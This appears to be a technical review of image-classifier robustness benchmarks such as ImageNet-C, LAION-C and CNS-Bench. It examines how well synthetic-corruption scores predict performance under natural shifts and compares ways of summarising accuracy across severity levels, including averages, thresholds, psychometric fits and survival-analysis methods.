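In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions, including 38 corruptions and several collections of unaltered photographs. One collection, ImageNetV2, is a newer test set built by repeating ImageNet's original collection procedure. ObjectNet shows objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds, and two other collections consist of video frames.

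For classifiers with ordinary training, clean accuracy alone explained almost all of the variation in accuracy on ImageNetV2, 95% on both ObjectNet and one video collection, and 83% on the other video collection. A classifier with a good ImageNet-C score will therefore usually do well on other photographs too, because it tends to have high clean accuracy.

Taori and colleagues tested whether corruption robustness adds anything by correlating it with effective robustness, which is the accuracy on the new photographs beyond what clean accuracy predicts. They used classifiers with special robustness training or extra training data. The square of each correlation is the share of the variation in one measure that the other explains.

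| Photographs | Correlation with corruption robustness | Variation explained (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 | 6 |
| ObjectNet | −0.01 | 0 |
| Video frames (ImageNet-Vid-Robust) | 0.61 | 37 |
| Video frames (YTBB-Robust) | 0.52 | 27 |

Taori and colleagues do not explain why the correlations are higher for video frames. One possible reason is that video frames often contain motion blur and compression artefacts, which are also in ImageNet-C. Training a ResNet-50 on JPEG-compressed images raised its accuracy on the YTBB frames by 6.3 percentage points, and training on Gaussian noise raised it by 4.0. Such training did not help consistently on the other collections.

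Robustness often failed to carry over even from one corruption to another. When the team trained ResNet-50s on one or a few of the ImageNet-C corruptions, the networks mostly became robust only to those. Some single corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted results on the photograph collections better than the others did. But networks trained on either one showed no substantial effective robustness on those photographs, so the correlation doesn't mean that training on these corruptions would help.

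### A test on real blurry photographs

Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion in *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020). They searched Flickr for ImageNet class names together with the word "blurry" and collected 1,000 photographs from 100 classes. They compared ten networks on these photographs and on the four blurs in ImageNet-C. The table gives error rates for seven of the networks.

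| Network | ImageNet-C blurs, error (%) | Real blur, error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 65 | 58.7 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 74 | 71.6 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-21k first | 59 | 54.8 |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 54 | 54.4 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment | 55 | 54.2 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 45 | 51.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 58 | 54.3 |

Every change that lowered the error on synthetic blur also lowered it on real blur. Across all ten networks, the two published error rates have a correlation of about 0.87, or 0.94 without the adversarially trained network, which did much worse than the others on both tests.

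The gains on real blur were much smaller, though. Combining DeepAugment and AugMix removed 20 points of error on the synthetic blurs and seven on the real ones. With 1,000 photographs, each error rate has a standard error of about 1.6 points. That is small enough to distinguish the best network from the ordinary ResNet-50, but too large to reliably rank networks half a point apart.

Hendrycks and colleagues also built ImageNet-R, whose renditions inspired the styles in CNS-Bench. DeepAugment and AugMix together lowered ResNet-50's error on it from 63.9% to 53.2%. But networks with similar ImageNet-C scores could perform quite differently on ImageNet-R. ResNet-50 had an mCE of 65.8 on ImageNet-C with ImageNet-21k pretraining and 65.3 with AugMix. On ImageNet-R, pretraining lowered its error by only 1.1 points, while AugMix lowered it by 5.0.

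The benefit did not extend to their other two datasets. One contains Google Street View pictures of shopfronts, which networks sort into 20 kinds of business. DeepAugment lowered ResNet-50's mCE on ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 60.4, but when a ResNet-50 was trained on shopfronts, the same method raised its error slightly, from 28.6% to 31.2% on pictures from an older camera system and from 56.7% to 59.1% on pictures from France.

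The other dataset, DeepFashion Remixed, tests whether networks can name the clothes in a picture when the viewpoint, zoom, size or amount of clothing hidden from view changes. Scores are mean average precision, where higher is better. AugMix raised the average score over these changes from 55.1 to 57.3, but raised the score on pictures like the training images slightly more, from 77.6 to 80.4. It made the networks better at recognising clothes in general, but no more robust to the changes.

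These last two experiments required new training on shopfronts and clothes, so they compare the effects of a training method on different tasks. They don't test the same classifier on both ImageNet-C and a new viewpoint.

### Why both results can hold

The two studies used different kinds of photograph. ImageNetV2 imitates ImageNet, so there is no reason to expect much more blur or noise in it, and handling blur well is unlikely to help a classifier much. The comparison with real blur used Flickr photographs chosen for being blurry. Taori and colleagues also averaged over many corruptions, whereas that comparison used only the four synthetic blurs.

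Hendrycks and colleagues compared raw error rates, which could in principle differ because of clean accuracy. Clean accuracy doesn't explain much here, because nine of the ten networks had clean error rates between 21.7% and 25.4%. The ResNet-50 trained with both DeepAugment and AugMix had a slightly higher clean error than the ordinary ResNet-50 (24.2% against 23.9%), yet it did best on real blur.

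When Taori and colleagues added ImageNet-R to their own analysis, they also found that DeepAugment and AugMix helped, with 11.2 points of effective robustness. They explicitly leave open the possibility that a specific corruption may predict a specific natural shift, and the evidence from both teams fits this narrower claim. Hendrycks and colleagues claim more when they call their results a "resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks, but their own shopfront and clothing tests show hardly any benefit.

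### When the training images resemble the test

Developers who follow the rules of ImageNet-C leave its 15 test corruptions out of their training images. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) shows that this may not be enough, because some permitted alterations look much like the forbidden ones. For example, overlaying several sideways-shifted copies of a photograph resembles motion blur, and solarizing inserts bright pixels, as impulse noise does.

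To measure such resemblance, they describe each alteration t by the average change it makes to the features φ that a trained network extracts from an image:

f(t) = average over images x of [φ(t(x)) − φ(x)].

They then draw a large number of alterations a from a training method and find the one that comes closest to the average version of a test corruption c:

minimal sample distance = min over a of ‖f(a) − average of f(c)‖.

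The formula uses the closest alteration because a network can learn from rare examples. In one experiment, networks trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur kept a low error on impulse noise until almost none of the training images contained it. A training method can therefore prepare a network for several corruptions at once, even if only a small fraction of the training images resembles each one.

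Mintun and colleagues tested the measure on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. They trained 512 networks, one for every possible subset of nine common alterations, five geometric and four that change colors. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so networks whose training images came closer to a corruption usually made fewer mistakes on it. Brightness was an exception, perhaps because it varies so much between photographs that the features describe it poorly.

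They then built a new test, ImageNet-C-bar, to check whether gains on ImageNet-C extend to dissimilar corruptions. They assembled a wider range of corruptions and selected ten that were far from those in ImageNet-C, as measured by the features. Training methods designed for robustness did markedly worse on the new test than on ImageNet-C, although some still did better than ordinary training.

Later results from Yang and colleagues show that the loss depends on the method. They report the following mCEs for ResNet-50 (lower is better):

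| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.7 | 79.4 |
| AugMix | 72.8 | 74.8 |
| TriAug | 70.3 | 75.5 |
| Mixup | 71.7 | 71.4 |

TriAug, another method that alters training images at random, has the best ImageNet-C score of the four but comes third on ImageNet-C-bar. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images, gains 5.0 points on ImageNet-C and 8.0 on ImageNet-C-bar. AugMix gains 3.9 points on ImageNet-C and 4.6 on ImageNet-C-bar, so its advantage here can't come only from resemblance to ImageNet-C. But this AugMix network does much worse on ImageNet-C than the one Hendrycks and colleagues tested, and a different training run might show a different pattern.

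### How far one method's gains carry over

Yang and colleagues tested their own method, Suppress and Diversify, on several benchmarks. Across 11 networks trained on full ImageNet, it improved mCE by an average of 3.7 points on ImageNet-C, but by only 1.7 on ImageNet-3DCC and 1.1 on ImageNet-C-bar. Four of the 11 networks got slightly worse on ImageNet-C-bar. For example, adding the method to AugMix improved mCE by 4.7 points on ImageNet-C but worsened it by 0.6 on ImageNet-C-bar.

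They also trained four small networks of newer types on ImageNet-100, a 100-class version of ImageNet. The table gives the mCE before and after adding the method.

| Network | ImageNet-100-C | ImageNet-100-C-bar | ImageNet-100-3DCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MambaOut-Femto | 60.0 → 57.6 | 54.7 → 56.3 | 57.7 → 57.5 |
| MobileViT-S | 88.8 → 87.3 | 92.5 → 91.6 | 84.8 → 85.1 |
| ViT-Tiny | 76.2 → 76.1 | 72.7 → 70.5 | 78.2 → 77.8 |
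| EfficientFormer-L1 | 73.7 → 74.4 | 66.3 → 63.4 | 65.2 → 64.0 |

Ranking the four networks by their gain on ImageNet-100-C gives the reverse of their ranking on ImageNet-100-C-bar. MambaOut-Femto gained the most on the first and got worse on the second, while EfficientFormer-L1 did the opposite. This could be a coincidence, since there are only four networks with one score each, and changes of about a point may be no larger than the difference between two training runs. Still, for these networks, the gain on ImageNet-100-C was not a useful estimate of the gain on the other corruptions.

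The method's gains could depend on which image changes the developers use to identify the stable parts of a network. Yang and colleagues report that it helped consistently with different choices, so the larger gains on ImageNet-C are less likely to come simply from overlap between those changes and the test corruptions.

ImageNet-C predicts the ranking of whole networks much better. Before the method was added, the 11 networks trained on full ImageNet had mCEs between 53.6 and 86.2. Of the 55 pairs, 50 were in the same order on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-C-bar. A large difference in ImageNet-C scores is therefore good evidence about other synthetic corruptions. A gain of three or four points from a new training method is much weaker evidence, because such gains often shrank or vanished.

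### Blur and compression in web-scale training data

Researchers could reasonably assume that ImageNet-C's corruptions would be new to networks trained only on ImageNet's photographs. Many newer models, however, train on hundreds of millions of images from the web, where blurred, noisy and heavily compressed images are common. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched one such dataset, LAION-400M, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms, and easily found images that looked like the test images.

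The developer of a web-trained model can't simply promise to leave the test corruptions out of its training data. A good score on blur therefore doesn't show whether the model would cope with an effect it has never seen. It still shows that the model can handle blur, which may be all a user needs to know.

Finding blurry images in LAION doesn't show how much they contributed to any model's score. To measure that, researchers would have to train the same model with and without them. The models also differ from older networks in size, design and the number of ordinary photographs they were trained on, all of which could improve their ImageNet-C scores.

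### Six distortions that should be new to any model

Li and colleagues designed LAION-C with effects that are rare even on the web:

- **Mosaic** replaces small tiles of the picture with other photographs of a similar color.
- **Glitched** shifts parts of the picture sideways and separates its color channels.
- **Vertical lines** redraws the picture in short, bent strokes.
- **Geometric shapes** covers it with overlapping circles, squares and stars.
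- **Stickers** covers it with small patches from other photographs.
- **Luminance checkerboard** lightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid.

Each distortion has five levels, as in ImageNet-C. Li and colleagues set the strongest level so that either people or a standard vision transformer would do no better than guessing. The stickers hide about 66% of the object at the first level and 92% at the fifth. The benchmark has 131,040 images in 16 broad categories such as dog, boat and chair, so guessing is right about 6% of the time.

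The LAION-C paper gives two more pieces of evidence that LAION-C is less familiar to web-trained models than ImageNet-C is. By FID, LAION-C is further from LAION than ImageNet-C is (about 70 against 40). Models also do much worse on LAION-C. The second piece of evidence is weaker, because an image can be difficult without being unfamiliar. A dog that is 92% hidden by stickers would be hard to recognize even for a model trained on many pictures with stickers.

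The distorted images still contain most of the information needed to recognize the objects. When Li and colleagues trained a large CLIP-based transformer on other photographs with the same distortions, its average accuracy rose from about 57% to 88%. The gain also shows how quickly the benchmark would lose its purpose if developers trained on it, and they ask developers not to.

Nineteen students each classified 600 distorted pictures in a laboratory to provide a human comparison. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, compared with 200 milliseconds in Shen and colleagues' study, and then had two seconds to choose a category. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the five levels. The first column of numbers covers all six distortions.

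| Model or observer | Average | Mosaic | Glitched | Geometric shapes | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-Giant | 67.5 | 48.8 | 70.8 | 81.0 | 53.4 |
| EVA-02-Large | 66.8 | 53.6 | 78.2 | 76.4 | 40.6 |
| CLIP ViT-Huge | 57.3 | 45.2 | 69.8 | 64.4 | 24.6 |
| GPT-4o | 54.1 | 42.8 | 65.1 | 54.2 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.2 | 34.9 | 46.2 | 60.9 | 38.1 |
| BEiT-v2-Large | 47.7 | 52.4 | 63.2 | 11.8 | 43.8 |
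| CLIP ConvNeXt-Base | 42.3 | 37.6 | 44.4 | 50.4 | 23.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 19.9 | 28.0 | 20.8 | 21.2 | 7.0 |
| Best person | 55.2 | 58.0 | 78.7 | 40.4 | 35.7 |
| Average person | 47.0 | 50.8 | 71.0 | 34.3 | 29.1 |

The best models beat the best people on average, mainly because they did better on distortions that cover the object or change its brightness. People did slightly better than any model in the table on the mosaic and glitched images. Each participant saw only two of the distortions, so the "best person" row combines several people.

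Li and colleagues suspect that models often use the background to classify images when the object is almost completely hidden. If a model identifies a boat from a few visible patches of water, its high score is weak evidence that it recognizes boats well. The models also tended to fail on different images than people did, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

The average hides large differences between models. BEiT-v2-Large and the CLIP version of ConvNeXt-Base have almost the same accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs (87.4% and 87.6%). BEiT is far better with stickers (43.8% against 23.2%) but far worse with geometric shapes (11.8% against 50.4%), although both distortions cover parts of the object. Li and colleagues suggest that training models to reconstruct hidden parts of images may help them recognize partly covered objects. BEiT was trained this way,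 so its low accuracy with geometric shapes is hard to reconcile with that explanation.

### Do the two benchmarks rank models differently?

Among 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, the rankings on ImageNet-C and LAION-C had a Kendall correlation of 0.66. Ignoring ties, this means the two benchmarks ranked about one in six pairs of models in opposite orders. The agreement would probably be higher if the comparison included weak models, because both benchmarks easily separate those from strong ones. LAION-C also spreads the strong models' scores further apart, which makes it more useful for choosing between them.

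The published LAION-C results include the 2024 versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced both, so the results don't show how well the general-purpose models of 2026 would do. The two models were also tested on only a sample of 48,000 images, and they chose a category in response to a written prompt, while the ordinary classifiers' scores come from their class probabilities.

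Recent ImageNet-C scores vary widely. The best network in Yang and colleagues' 2026 results, a ConvNeXt-Base, has an mCE of 50.7, while large DINOv2-type models score about 30. Differences in model size and training data probably explain much of that gap, so it isn't a fair comparison of methods. It also doesn't establish which of these models would do best on LAION-C.

### What is known about viewpoint, lighting and weather

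All the correlations above are between scores on two fixed test sets. None of them relates models' ImageNet-C scores to their accuracy as viewpoint, lighting or weather changes continuously.

Taori and colleagues ran the closest test of this kind, also using short stretches of video. They checked whether a classifier correctly labelled a chosen frame and its neighbors, up to ten frames in either direction. The camera and the object move slightly between these frames, as in a small continuous shift. Corruption robustness was largely uncorrelated with effective robustness on this test, though it correlated moderately with accuracy on the single frames.

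CNS-Bench tests gradual weather and style changes, and its results can be compared with ImageNet-C results for the same network designs. ResNet-152 has a lower mCE than ResNet-18 on ImageNet-C (69.3 versus 84.7), but their corruption errors on CNS-Bench are almost equal. ResNet-152 does lose less accuracy as the generated shifts grow, so whether its advantage carries over depends on the measure. Two networks are also far too few to establish a correlation.

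Yang and colleagues provide more direct evidence about real weather, though for a different task, semantic segmentation. In this task, a network labels every pixel in an image, and the score measures how well its regions overlap with the correct ones. They tested six network designs on street scenes with synthetic corruptions (Cityscapes-C) and on real scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness (ACDC). The table shows how many points their method added to the score.

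| Network | Synthetic corruptions | Real conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Mask2Former | +6.3 | −0.2 |
| CCNet | +4.0 | −0.3 |
| DANet | +4.0 | +0.1 |
| PSPNet | +3.5 | +1.6 |
| GCNet | +3.5 | +3.8 |
| DeepLabV3+ | +3.0 | +0.1 |

The average gain was about four points on the synthetic corruptions and less than one on the real scenes. Only GCNet kept its full gain. Mask2Former gained the most on the synthetic corruptions but got slightly worse on the real scenes. The real scenes aren't graded by severity, so we can't tell from them whether the method would delay failure as fog thickens.

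For viewpoint and camera settings, the evidence comes from tests of training methods that greatly improve ImageNet-C scores. Two such methods, AugMix and DeepAugment, did not lead to good scores on the harmful viewpoints of ImageNet-V, and together they slightly lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on the rephotographed images of ImageNet-ES. In the clothing test, AugMix also gave no extra robustness to changes in viewpoint and zoom.

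Testers could measure the missing correlation without building a new benchmark. They could run several dozen public classifiers on ImageNet-C, the published CNS-Bench images and random views of 3D objects, then correlate the results while controlling for clean accuracy.

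## Which number should summarise an accuracy curve?

To compare many classifiers across several tests, a tester usually reduces each accuracy curve to one number. The choice of number can decide which classifier comes out ahead, as in this invented example (accuracy in percent):

| Classifier | Clean | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 88 | 85 | 80 | 68 | 44 |
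| B | 80 | 79 | 78 | 75 | 70 | 58 |

Four common scores give the following results:

| Score | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy over levels 1 to 5 (%) | 73 | 72 | A |
| Mean accuracy drop (points) | 17 | 8 | B |
| Accuracy at level 5 (%) | 44 | 58 | B |
| Level at which accuracy falls to 70% | 3.83 | 4.00 | B |

The last row uses linear interpolation between levels. A's accuracy falls from 80% at level 3 to 68% at level 4, so it reaches 70% 10/12 of the way between them. The two curves cross at about level 3.7 under the same interpolation, because A leads by five points at level 3 and trails by two at level 4. Both classifiers are about 71.4% accurate there.

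Mean accuracy is the chance of a correct label if all five levels are equally common. A's mean is one point higher, but A is nine points ahead at level 1 and 14 points behind at level 5.

The mean drop doesn't reflect that A is ten points more accurate than B before the shift. B loses nine points fewer than A on average, so its mean drop is much better, but its mean accuracy is still one point lower. A nearly useless classifier can have an even smaller mean drop because it has little accuracy to lose.

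Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced their relative corruption error with such pairs in mind, where the classifier that makes more errors overall is also the one "degrading more gracefully". Dünkel and colleagues suggest that this classifier might be preferable to one that fails suddenly. In the example, it is preferable only above level 3.7, unless the user values steady accuracy for its own sake. VMamba and ConvNeXt-B were a similar pair on CNS-Bench.

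Accuracy at the hardest level matters to someone planning for severe conditions. But it uses only one point on the curve, and the suite's designer chooses that point. If the suite had stopped at level 3, A would have led 80% to 75%.

If A's curve were above B's at every severity, A would do better on every average and every accuracy threshold, and only the drop could still favor B. The choice among averages and thresholds therefore matters most when curves cross. Curves also cross in tests of adversarial robustness. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) compares five classifiers of small images at three fixed limits on attack size. The rankings differed between limits because the curves crossed several times. The paper recommends comparing whole curves, but a user who has to pick one classifier still needs to know which severities matter.

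### Weighting the levels

A user who knows how often each severity occurs can weight the levels accordingly. Suppose that conditions are mostly mild, with 40% of shifted images at level 1, 30% at level 2, 20% at level 3, 7% at level 4 and 3% at level 5. A's expected accuracy is then

0.40 × 88 + 0.30 × 85 + 0.20 × 80 + 0.07 × 68 + 0.03 × 44 = 82.8%.

B's weighted average accuracy is 76.6%, compared with about 83% for A. Reversing the weights to represent mostly severe conditions puts B ahead, 67% to 63%.

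Equal weights also assume that the strongest corruption is as common as the weakest, which is unlikely in most places where people use cameras. In the example, A's lead in mean accuracy is fragile. Equal weighting gives level 5 a 20% share of the images, and A loses its lead once that share exceeds about 25%, with the other levels splitting the rest equally.

Frequency may not be the only consideration, since a mistake in a blizzard may do more harm than one in light snow. With the mostly mild weights, an error at level 5 would have to do about 16 times as much harm as any other error before B became the better choice. The weights and the harm from errors depend on how the classifier is used, so a benchmark's designers can't settle them for everyone. If they publish accuracy at each level, users can apply their own weights and estimates of harm.

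### The ends and spacing of the scale

Another common summary is the area under the accuracy curve, divided by the width of the severity range. With straight lines between levels, this summary is 77.6% for A and 74.2% for B from the clean images to level 5. A's lead is larger than in the five-level mean because the area also includes the range between the clean images and level 1.

Which classifier scores higher depends on where the range ends. Between levels 3 and 5, B leads by 68.3% to 65.0%. If a sixth level reduced A to 20% and B to 40%, the areas from clean images to level 6 would be equal, at 70%.

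RichardWebster, Anthony and Scheirer (2016) use the area under the accuracy curve to compare different kinds of image change in *PsyPhy*, a framework for testing vision models. They warn that when a setting has no natural maximum, such as blur width, the comparison depends on the limit the experimenter chose.

Changing the spacing of the severity levels can also change which classifier has the larger area. If a separate measure of severity puts the five levels at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0, the areas are 68.6% for A and 70.0% for B, although the images and predictions are unchanged. The step from level 4 to level 5, where B has its largest lead, now takes up half of the scale instead of a fifth. Shen and colleagues' VIF-based area has a fixed range and spacing, but a different image-quality metric would space the images differently.

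Comparing areas also lets one classifier's lead cancel the other's, which is why Shen and colleagues used two separate indices to compare networks with people. On the original scale, averaged over the full range, A's lead below the crossing is 5.1 points and B's lead above it is 1.7, leaving a 3.4-point gap in total area.

### Thresholds depend on the cutoff

A threshold is the severity at which accuracy falls to a chosen value. It suits a user with a minimum requirement, such as a camera system that must be right at least 75% of the time. As with failure points, stretching the severity scale doesn't change which classifier has the higher threshold, but moving the cutoff can:

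| Accuracy cutoff | A falls to it at level | B falls to it at level |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.00 | 0 (clean images) |
| 75% | 3.42 | 3.00 |
| 70% | 3.83 | 4.00 |
| 60% | 4.33 | 4.83 |
| 50% | 4.75 | above 5, if at all |

The curves cross at 71.4% accuracy, so cutoffs above that put A first and lower ones put B first. A cutoff of 70% is just low enough to put B first in this example, though it might look like a neutral choice.

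A threshold is also less certain where the curve is flatter, because its standard error is roughly the standard error of the accuracy divided by the steepness of the curve. With 1,000 images per level, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 1.4 points. A loses 12 points per level at that accuracy, so its threshold is uncertain by about 0.12 levels. B loses only five points per level just before level 4, so its threshold is even less certain. The gap of 0.17 levels between them could therefore easily be due to chance.

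### Thresholds in psychophysics

Psychophysics, the study of how people's responses depend on the physical properties of what they perceive, has long used such thresholds. Its main tool is the psychometric function, which Wichmann and Hill (2001), in *The psychometric function*, describe as relating an observer's performance to a physical quantity of the stimulus. The companion paper, *The Psychometric Function II*, gives the usual formula:

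ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) F(x).

Here x is the strength of the stimulus, such as the contrast of a pattern, and F is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. One parameter of F sets its position, and another sets its slope. γ is the lower limit of performance, often the success rate from guessing, which is 1/16 with 16 equally likely categories. λ is the lapse rate, the error rate that remains however strong the stimulus is. For an image shift, performance falls as severity rises, so the curve slopes downward.

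Researchers often place the threshold where F is one half, midway between the upper and lower limits. Like the accuracy drop, this threshold removes differences in clean accuracy between classifiers. If accuracy from guessing is negligible, the midpoint is 45% for A and 40% for B. A reaches its midpoint just before level 5, while B is still at 58% at that level. B therefore has the better threshold, although A's higher accuracy on clean images doesn't count towards it.

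This correction makes more sense for people than for classifiers. *Fitting the psychometric function* explains that researchers usually attribute people's misses on very strong stimuli to lapses of attention or faulty equipment. A classifier's errors on clean photographs are part of its performance, so a tester who uses a midpoint threshold should report clean accuracy beside it. Psychologists also disagree about how to estimate the lapse rate, a dispute Prins addresses in *The Psychometric Function and the Lapse Rate*. Testers of classifiers can largely avoid this problem by measuring accuracy on thousands of clean photographs.

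### What thresholds have shown about vision models

In *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses*, Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021) had 20 people and eight networks sort noisy pictures into 16 categories, then fitted S-shaped curves to their accuracy. They measured the signal in each picture on a scale from 0 (only noise) to 1 (no noise) and estimated the threshold, which is the signal level needed for 50% accuracy. A lower threshold is better because it means the person or network tolerates more noise.

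| Noise | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Independent from pixel to pixel | 0.255 | 0.535 |
| Correlated between neighboring pixels | 0.315 | 0.446 |

On average, people needed more signal with correlated noise, and the networks needed more with independent noise. People and networks had similar accuracy on clean pictures, so clean accuracy does not explain the difference.

In one case from the same study, a threshold alone would mislead. When Jang and colleagues trained the network VGG-19 at a single noise level, lowering the signal in the training images shifted its accuracy curve toward noisier test images but reduced its accuracy on clean ones. Training on a mixture of clean and noisy images avoided most of this loss.

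RichardWebster and colleagues tested five networks at 200 levels of each change, with smaller steps near the start. With this fine sampling, they found that the networks performed well as contrast fell, until it was very low, but failed quickly as contrast rose. Testing in only one direction would have missed this difference. However, for each class, they started from the image that the network labelled correctly with the highest score. The curves therefore describe favorable images, which may differ between networks.

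*Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) applies the method to models that answer questions about images. It defines the detection threshold as the contrast at which a model answers "yes" half the time, and sensitivity as one divided by that threshold. A model that often answered "yes" regardless of the image would appear more sensitive than it is, unless the fitted curve allowed for a high rate of guessing.

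The position and slope of a curve can also measure different things. In *Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026) generated 300 pictures ranging from duck to rabbit and showed them to people and eight ImageNet classifiers. The classifiers generally switched from "duck" to "rabbit" earlier and more sharply than people did. Neither answer is wrong for a picture halfway between the two, so the switch isn't a failure point. The classifiers' slopes also depend on their confidence, because Hu and colleagues simulated each classifier's answers by sampling from its predicted probabilities.

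### Failure points as time-to-event data

Statisticians have methods for analysing the time until an event, such as the return of a disease. These methods also work for failure points if severity replaces time and the first wrong label is the event.

In medicine, a doctor who examines a patient once a year may know only that the disease returned between two visits. *Regression models for interval censored data using parametric pseudo-observations* calls this interval censoring. If the patient is still healthy at the last visit, the disease may return later or never, which is right censoring. Both occur in a test with fixed levels. Suppose that no image recovers after its first failure. For every 100 images, the accuracies of A and B then imply these failure points:

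| First failure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| On the clean image | 10 | 20 |
| Above 0, up to level 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Above level 1, up to level 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Above level 2, up to level 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Above level 3, up to level 4 | 12 | 5 |
| Above level 4, up to level 5 | 24 | 12 |
| Above level 5, if at all | 44 | 58 |

Averaging only the observed failures, with each placed in the middle of its interval, gives 3.0 for A and 1.9 for B. B looks much worse because this average leaves out the 58 images on which B did best.

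One solution is to assign a failure point of 5 to every image that is still classified correctly at the end of the test. The average failure points are then 3.88 for A and 3.71 for B, the same as the areas under the two accuracy curves before division by the width of the range. The average and the area are equal if no image is classified correctly again after it first fails.

The middle of the interval is only a guess. The averages would be 3.65 and 3.60 if every failure came at the start of its interval, and 4.11 and 3.82 if every failure came at the end. These ranges overlap, so the five levels alone don't prove that A has the later average failure point. *On Window Mean Survival Time With Interval‐Censored Data* compares similar choices for medical data.

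Time-to-event methods can also separate the rate of failure from clean accuracy. Of the 68 images that A still labels correctly at level 4, it fails on 24 by level 5, or 35%. B fails on 12 of 70, or 17%. B has the lower rate at every step, and stretching the severity scale doesn't change these percentages. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) models these failure rates for language models, using conversation turns instead of time. A similar model for images could test whether classifiers fail on small objects at lower severity than on large ones.

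When every image has the same levels, a tester can find the share that has not yet failed at each level by counting. Counting is not enough if the levels differ between images, as they do when the tester measures each image's severity separately. *Causal mediation analysis for time-to-event outcomes on the Restricted Mean Survival Time* describes Turnbull's algorithm, which combines overlapping intervals into one estimate. According to *Nonparametric Estimation of Transition Intensities in Interval‐Censored Markov Multistate Models Without Loops*, ignoring the intervals can bias the results.

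These methods usually assume that when an image's record ends is unrelated to its risk of failure. A filter for unrecognisable images may break this assumption. If it removes a husky at scale 2.0 because snow hides most of the dog, that image was probably closer to failure than the ones that remain. Treating it as an ordinary right-censored image would make the classifier look more robust than it is.

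A classifier may never fail on some images, however far the shift goes. Medical statisticians use cure-rate models, such as the one in *A support vector machine-based cure rate model for interval censored data*, when some patients may never have the event being studied. But a test that ends at level 5 can't by itself show whether the classifier would fail on an image at level 5.1 or never fail on it.

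### Images that fail and recover

The link between failure points and accuracy breaks down when images recover. Suppose that a classifier gives these results for four images:

| Image | Clean | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Right | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| 2 | Right | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| 3 | Right | Right | Wrong | Right | Right | Wrong |
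| 4 | Right | Wrong | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| **Accuracy (%)** | 100 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 50 | 25 |
| **Never failed so far (%)** | 100 | 75 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

Accuracy on the four images stays at 75% from level 1 to level 3, but the classifier gets a different image wrong at each level. By level 3, it has misclassified three of the four.

For a single photograph taken at snow level 3, the relevant figure is 75%. If a camera watches the same object as snow builds up to level 3, and any mistake is serious, the relevant figure is the worst-case robustness up to that level, which is 25%.

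Adding levels between the existing ones can reveal brief failures, so the share that has never failed can only fall or stay the same, while accuracy at the existing levels doesn't change. A classifier may therefore appear to fail earlier on a test with 50 levels than on one with five, because 50 levels give it more chances to make a mistake. Comparing first failures between classifiers requires the same levels and, for effects such as noise, the same random patterns.

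Fine sampling also takes more work. A tester could reduce the work by repeatedly halving the interval between a correct label and a wrong one, though this search finds only one place where the label changes from right to wrong. Ten halvings shrink a range of five levels to about 0.005. For image 3, however, the search could find the failure between levels 4 and 5 and miss the earlier one between levels 1 and 2.

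## How can classifiers be compared fairly across benchmarks?

Suppose a classifier ranks second on ImageNet-C and seventh on CNS-Bench. ImageNet-C applies pixel effects to photographs of 1,000 classes, while CNS-Bench uses generated images of 100 classes in different weather and styles. The two benchmarks also sample different strengths of these changes. Any of these differences could explain the change in rank, so a tester who wants to find the cause has to vary them one at a time.

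### Changing only the number of levels

To isolate the effect of sampling, a tester can take one nuisance with a continuous setting, measure accuracy at many strengths, and then discard most of the measurements. For Gaussian blur, the test could go like this:

1. Blur the same 5,000 photographs at 101 widths, from 0 to 10 pixels in steps of 0.1.
2. Run every classifier on all the images. Rank the classifiers by average accuracy, and find the width at which each one falls to a chosen accuracy, such as 70%.
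3. Keep only the five widths from ImageNet-C (1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 pixels) and calculate the results again.
4. Repeat the calculation with five evenly spaced widths, from 2 to 10 pixels.

The photographs, the classes and the type of blur stay the same, so any change in the results must come from the choice of blur levels. If the evenly spaced widths reproduce the full ranking and ImageNet-C's widths don't, the placement of the levels matters more than their number. The test needs about 505,000 predictions per classifier, roughly a seventh of a full ImageNet-C run.

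The spacing of the tested levels can change the estimated failure level even if it doesn't change the ranking. Suppose that a classifier's accuracy is 80% at a width of 2 pixels, 79% at 2.6, 60% at 2.8 and 58% at 3. Interpolating between all four measurements gives an accuracy of 70% at about 2.7 pixels. Interpolating between only the measurements at 2 and 3 pixels gives 70% at 2.45.

Shen and colleagues compared rankings and Dünkel and colleagues tested seven contrast levels, but neither test isolates the number of levels in this way.

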